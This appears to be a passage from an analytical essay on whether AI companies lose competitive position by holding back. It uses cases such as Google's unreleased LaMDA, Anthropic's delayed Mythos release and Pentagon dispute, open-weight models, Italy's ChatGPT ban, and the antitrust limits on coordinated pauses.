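A lasting narrowing of the compute gap would most likely come from China getting better at making chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, although commercial use is probably years away. If Chinese engineers make it work in factories, they will keep that skill even if the controls are lifted, along with anything they learn about making advanced memory or raising yields. French spinners kept a similar advantage for decades after Napoleon's blockade. Once China had these skills, Washington could no longer restore the gap by tightening its rules.

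Chinese factories making advanced chips in volume on their own EUV machines would be strong evidence of that outcome, especially if leading laboratories chose to train on those chips when they could also buy Nvidia's. The controls would be responsible only if China reached that point sooner than it would have under its 2014 plan. If Chinese output keeps growing but yields stay low and laboratories still pay large premiums for Nvidia's chips, the controls will have cost Nvidia much of the Chinese market but preserved the American lead in compute.

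## When one company holds back

A company that holds back has less protection than a country. If the United States paused, its nearest rival would start several months behind, but a single American laboratory that paused would leave others with nearly equal models selling to the same customers. Investors could move their money, and researchers could take what they know to a competitor. The company would also have bills to pay while it waited. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). A company that stopped earning might have to give up its data centres, which a country can keep during a pause.

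The same mobility can help a company recover. Customers who left easily may come back easily, and a company can hire its rivals' researchers or license their technology. So companies should both lose and regain position faster than countries do.

### The chatbot Google did not release

In January 2020 Google researchers described a chatbot called Meena, and in May 2021 the company demonstrated its successor, LaMDA. Google did not open either one to the general public. Two of the engineers behind them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed for a release. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives refused because the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The two men left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

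OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told staff in December that the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation, according to CNBC.

Google also had a commercial reason for caution. Search advertising brought in $162 billion in 2022, more than half of its parent company Alphabet's revenue, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves people with fewer advertisements to click. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, on 21 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Bard still made things up, which was the problem Google had given as its reason for waiting, and a mistake in Bard's first advertisement had helped to cut Alphabet's market value by about $100 billion in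 a day. Google's worry about safety and reputation was probably genuine, but it no longer kept the company from releasing a chatbot once a rival had done so.

Google lost very little of its old market. Its share of web searches was about 92 per cent when ChatGPT came out and dipped just below 90 per cent in late 2024, according to StatCounter, a web analytics firm. Its search advertising revenue grew to $198 billion that year.

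Google had no share of the chatbot market when it held back LaMDA, so it lost only the share it would have won by releasing first. That share might have been large, but going first did not guarantee success. Meta released a chatbot in August 2022 that few people remember, and in November it withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days of complaints about invented facts.

In January 2025 Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, received about 6 per cent of visits to AI chatbot sites, while ChatGPT received about 87 per cent, according to the traffic analysts Similarweb. A year later Gemini had more than 21 per cent and ChatGPT about 65 per cent. Alphabet reported 750 million monthly users of the Gemini app at the end of 2025. Google recovered more fully in capability. Gemini 3 topped several public rankings in November 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a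 "code red", as Google's managers had done three years earlier. Gemini 4 is now among the strongest models on the market.

Google was better placed than most companies to recover this way. It designs its own AI chips, and it can put Gemini in front of people who already use its search engine and phones. In 2024 it reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought Shazeer back. Google had regained the lost capability within about three years, but ChatGPT still had three times as many visits as Gemini. Some of that gap looks lasting, since many people got used to using ChatGPT while Google had no competing chatbot to offer.

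### Claude in 2022 and Mythos in 2026

Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023, the company explained that it had begun to offer Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic had held Claude back to avoid speeding up the field, and it stopped when holding back no longer served that purpose.

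Anthropic may have given up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot. In January 2026 Claude still had only about 2 per cent of chatbot visits, by Similarweb's count. But Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and its sales to them have grown extremely fast. A company can therefore miss one market and succeed in the next, as American satellite companies did with Starlink.

Anthropic's second major delay is better documented. It had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, quotes Amodei as saying "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In the meantime Anthropic gave access to selected organisations working on cyber defence. The group grew from about 40 in April, including Microsoft, Google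 and Apple, to about 150 by 2 June, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

A company that holds back a finished model loses selling time but not capability. If it is six months ahead of its rivals and waits four months before selling its best model, it has two months instead of six to sell something no rival can match.

In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had first had the Mythos models about eight months earlier, and had released them about four months after that. In this one skill, the delay in release seems to have taken up about half of the time before a Chinese rival came close.

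Critics suspected that the delay was partly marketing. Altman had described Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing", and restricting a model to 40 organisations attracts attention. Anthropic was also short of computing power that spring, according to Particle News, so it might have struggled to serve everyone who wanted Mythos. If so, it would have given up less by waiting than it appeared to. Still, Amodei's account fits the timing, because the general release came with the new safeguards and the early partners were using the model for defence.

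Safety and profit overlap in Anthropic's ordinary business too. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's work to prevent catastrophes also makes its models more reliable and easier to control, which most businesses want. So a rise in sales does not prove that a safety measure was insincere. The clearest evidence of a safety motive is a decision the company could expect to lose money on, and the best example is its refusal of the Pentagon's terms.

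### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026), and Claude became the first frontier model authorised for the US government's classified networks. The company's terms prohibited its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) sets out what followed:

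- In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts.
- On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.
- On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk.
- On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which meant by early September.

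President Trump had also told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks.

Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, kept growing from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the start of June. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. The third-quarter figure works out to about $185 million a day, so the entire Pentagon contract was worth little more than one day's sales.

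More than the contract was at stake, because the label also bars defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic told the courts that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Its quarterly growth rates imply revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months of the year, so a loss of $3 billion, for example, would have been about a twelfth of what it would otherwise have earned. The company would have grown even faster without the dispute, but it did not collapse. Growth slowed from about 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Nobody has shown that the dispute was the reason, and few companies of that size could have kept up the earlier rate.

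More damage may follow. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Anthropic also warned of "political backlash" against its position on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Companies list nearly every conceivable danger in a prospectus, so these warnings are weak evidence that customers have left.

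In the military market, however, Anthropic lost an early lead, and eight companies now have agreements for the same networks. A better model may not win the business back, because the Pentagon objects to Anthropic's terms. A federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but in September a divided appeals court upheld the supply-chain label. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude.

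Anthropic therefore did lose position by refusing, though much of the loss came from the Pentagon's retaliation. If the Pentagon had just let the contract lapse, Anthropic would have lost a small account and kept its access to defence contractors. A company deciding whether to hold back has to consider how its government will react as well as what its rivals will do.

### Open-weight models

Most leading American AI companies sell access to their best models but keep the weights (the trained parameters) private. They do this partly for safety, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, and partly to make money. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was a stronger reason than safety for keeping the details of GPT-4 secret. So it would be misleading to blame restraint for all the ground American companies have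 lost in open-weight models.

American companies never stopped releasing open-weight models entirely. Meta released the weights of its Llama models from 2023, and OpenAI released two smaller open-weight models in August 2025. But Meta's Llama 4 disappointed many developers in spring 2025, just as Chinese models were improving quickly. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that Chinese developers had narrowly overtaken American ones in downloads of new open-weight models, with about 17 per cent against 16 per cent over a year. The Chinese lead in use has since become a political issue in Washington.

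On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap and easy to customise and worked well. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

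If the chairmen are right about the years, customers depend on these models much more than download counts can show. A company that has trained a model further on its own data and built products around it would have to repeat much of that work with a replacement. But the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work, so they had reason to stress the danger. The companies they named also chose these models recently, which suggests they can change suppliers when a better offer appears.

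Amazon is now making such an offer with Ergo, an open-weight model it released on 1 December and presents as an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent. If a customer can spot failures cheaply, each task Ergo completes costs about an eighth as much as one Claude completes.

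Ergo's real competitors are Chinese, though, and Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests. Ergo has been available for only a few days, so we can't yet tell whether American companies will switch to it from Chinese models. If they move to Ergo or its successors within a year or so, the Chinese gains will have depended on what American AI developers chose to release. The loss will look much more likely to last if companies stay with Chinese models even when an American one is as good and as cheap.

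### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said the company had no legal basis for training on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. Although this withdrawal was involuntary, its effects show how a short absence affects a supplier whose customers can switch quickly.

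The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first compared more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. After Italy banned ChatGPT, the Italians' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Interest in tools that get around internet blocks also rose, so some Italians probably kept using ChatGPT. In the economists' later study of more than 36,000 developers, less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The first result is therefore weak evidence that the ban crippled Italian programmers.

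Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI did roughly 9 per cent worse during the ban than shares in less exposed ones. That is a large effect for losing one product for four weeks. One explanation is that investors feared a longer ban or stricter rules for other AI tools.

These studies measured what happened to ChatGPT's users, not OpenAI's share of the Italian market. But rivals had little time or opportunity to gain market share there. Google did not offer Bard in Italy until July, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which remained available, ran on OpenAI's technology. There is no sign that OpenAI suffered a lasting loss.

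### Which losses lasted

The length of the absence partly explains why these cases differ. Italy's regulator told OpenAI what it had to do to return and set a deadline of 30 April, so few people had reason to make permanent changes. Anthropic likewise tied the release of Mythos to better safeguards. Google gave no date for releasing LaMDA. The lack of a date probably had little effect on OpenAI, which was building chatbots anyway, but it mattered to Google's engineers, two of whom left.

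Competitive advantages lasted longer when customers had few substitutes. ChatGPT gained its most durable advantage when it had almost no competition, because its users got into the habit of opening it. By 2026 many companies offered good models, so business customers who could not get Mythos could buy something nearly as good, and they could switch to Mythos in June with little trouble.

Ordinary customers invest very little in a chatbot. Companies that have built their products on a Chinese model invest more, as do military departments that have to approve software for classified networks, so a loss is most likely to persist in those two markets.

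Google recovered in large part because its restraint had not affected its underlying advantages. American cotton regained its British market for much the same reason. A smaller company with the same three-year setback might not have survived to use such advantages. Anthropic's equivalent advantage was a model that customers wanted enough to ignore the company's very public quarrel with the government.

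The question of trust is the hardest of the five to answer here, because restraint can strengthen trust with one customer and weaken it with another. A bank may value a supplier that refuses dangerous uses, while the Pentagon sees the same refusal as a reason to doubt that the software will be available when needed. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk.

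### Why Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards its models would need as they became more capable. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Versions before 3.0 also warned that Anthropic might change its commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

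On 24 February 2026, the same day that Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. That month Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms and held back its best models. A company's written promises are evidently a poor guide to how much restraint it will show in a particular case.

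Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives the argument for the change. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument applies the claim that restraint cedes position to a single company. The policy adds that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

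Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving what it calls a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress has doubled, probably because AI is doing much of the research, and the trend points to still faster progress.

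In the first situation, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

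Anthropic does not promise to delay in the middle case, in which several companies are level and at least one is careless. This is also the most likely case, since leads last only months and outsiders can rarely tell what a rival has in its laboratory. An April revision added that Anthropic might pause in other circumstances, and the policy says it "would strongly consider" doing so. That leaves the decision to the company's managers when they would have the most to lose by stopping.

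The threshold may be close, given METR's central estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in pace. In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold concerns an actual speed-up in progress. The promise to delay would not apply if AI did much of the research but overall progress stayed at the same pace.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. He asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot. The best reply is that a promise nobody expected the company to keep would have been worth little anyway. But Anthropic's evidence that it had to give up the promise is weak. The four-month delay of Mythos used up part of Anthropic's lead without visibly harming its sales. Nobody knows what a year-long pause would do, and the old policy could have required one.

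### Acting together, and the risk of a lawsuit

A company that fears pausing alone has a reason to seek an agreement, and that reason grows stronger with more rivals. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) restates a standard game theory result about shared harms. Suppose that releasing a risky model early earns a company 10 and does harm worth 30, spread equally among all the companies. With two companies, each bears 15 of that harm, so neither gains by releasing. With five, each bears only 6, so each gains by releasing, although all five would be better off if none did. Repeated dealings can make restraint stable, but only if the companies can detect violations and respond to them.

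Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists ways laboratories could cooperate, from testing one another's models to pausing development when a model crosses a danger threshold. But agreements between rivals to limit what they produce are highly suspect under competition law, because customers usually end up paying more and getting less, whatever reason the companies give. Felstead argues that the mere possibility of legal action may deter laboratories from cooperating even where the law would allow it.

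On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

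The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement, because each company is free to slow down on its own. Similar public statements by several executives are weak evidence of one, especially since the companies have kept releasing models. But defending such a case is expensive, and a plaintiff who wins can recover three times the damages. A cautious company lawyer might advise against the kind of talks that would reduce what a company loses by holding back.

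Under a general antitrust exemption, companies could use safety as an excuse to keep prices high or newcomers out. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from a business group in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could help companies test jointly and share safety incidents. It would probably not be enough for an agreement to stop training models, because such an agreement directly limits output.

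Anthropic's promise to match competitors' safety measures suggests an alternative to negotiating an agreement. Each company could announce the conditions under which it would delay, then act on what it saw the others do. That should carry less legal risk than an agreement, although a court might still ask whether the announcements amounted to one. It would work only if companies could see one another's safeguards, so the outside evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit could matter more for this purpose than any promise to pause.
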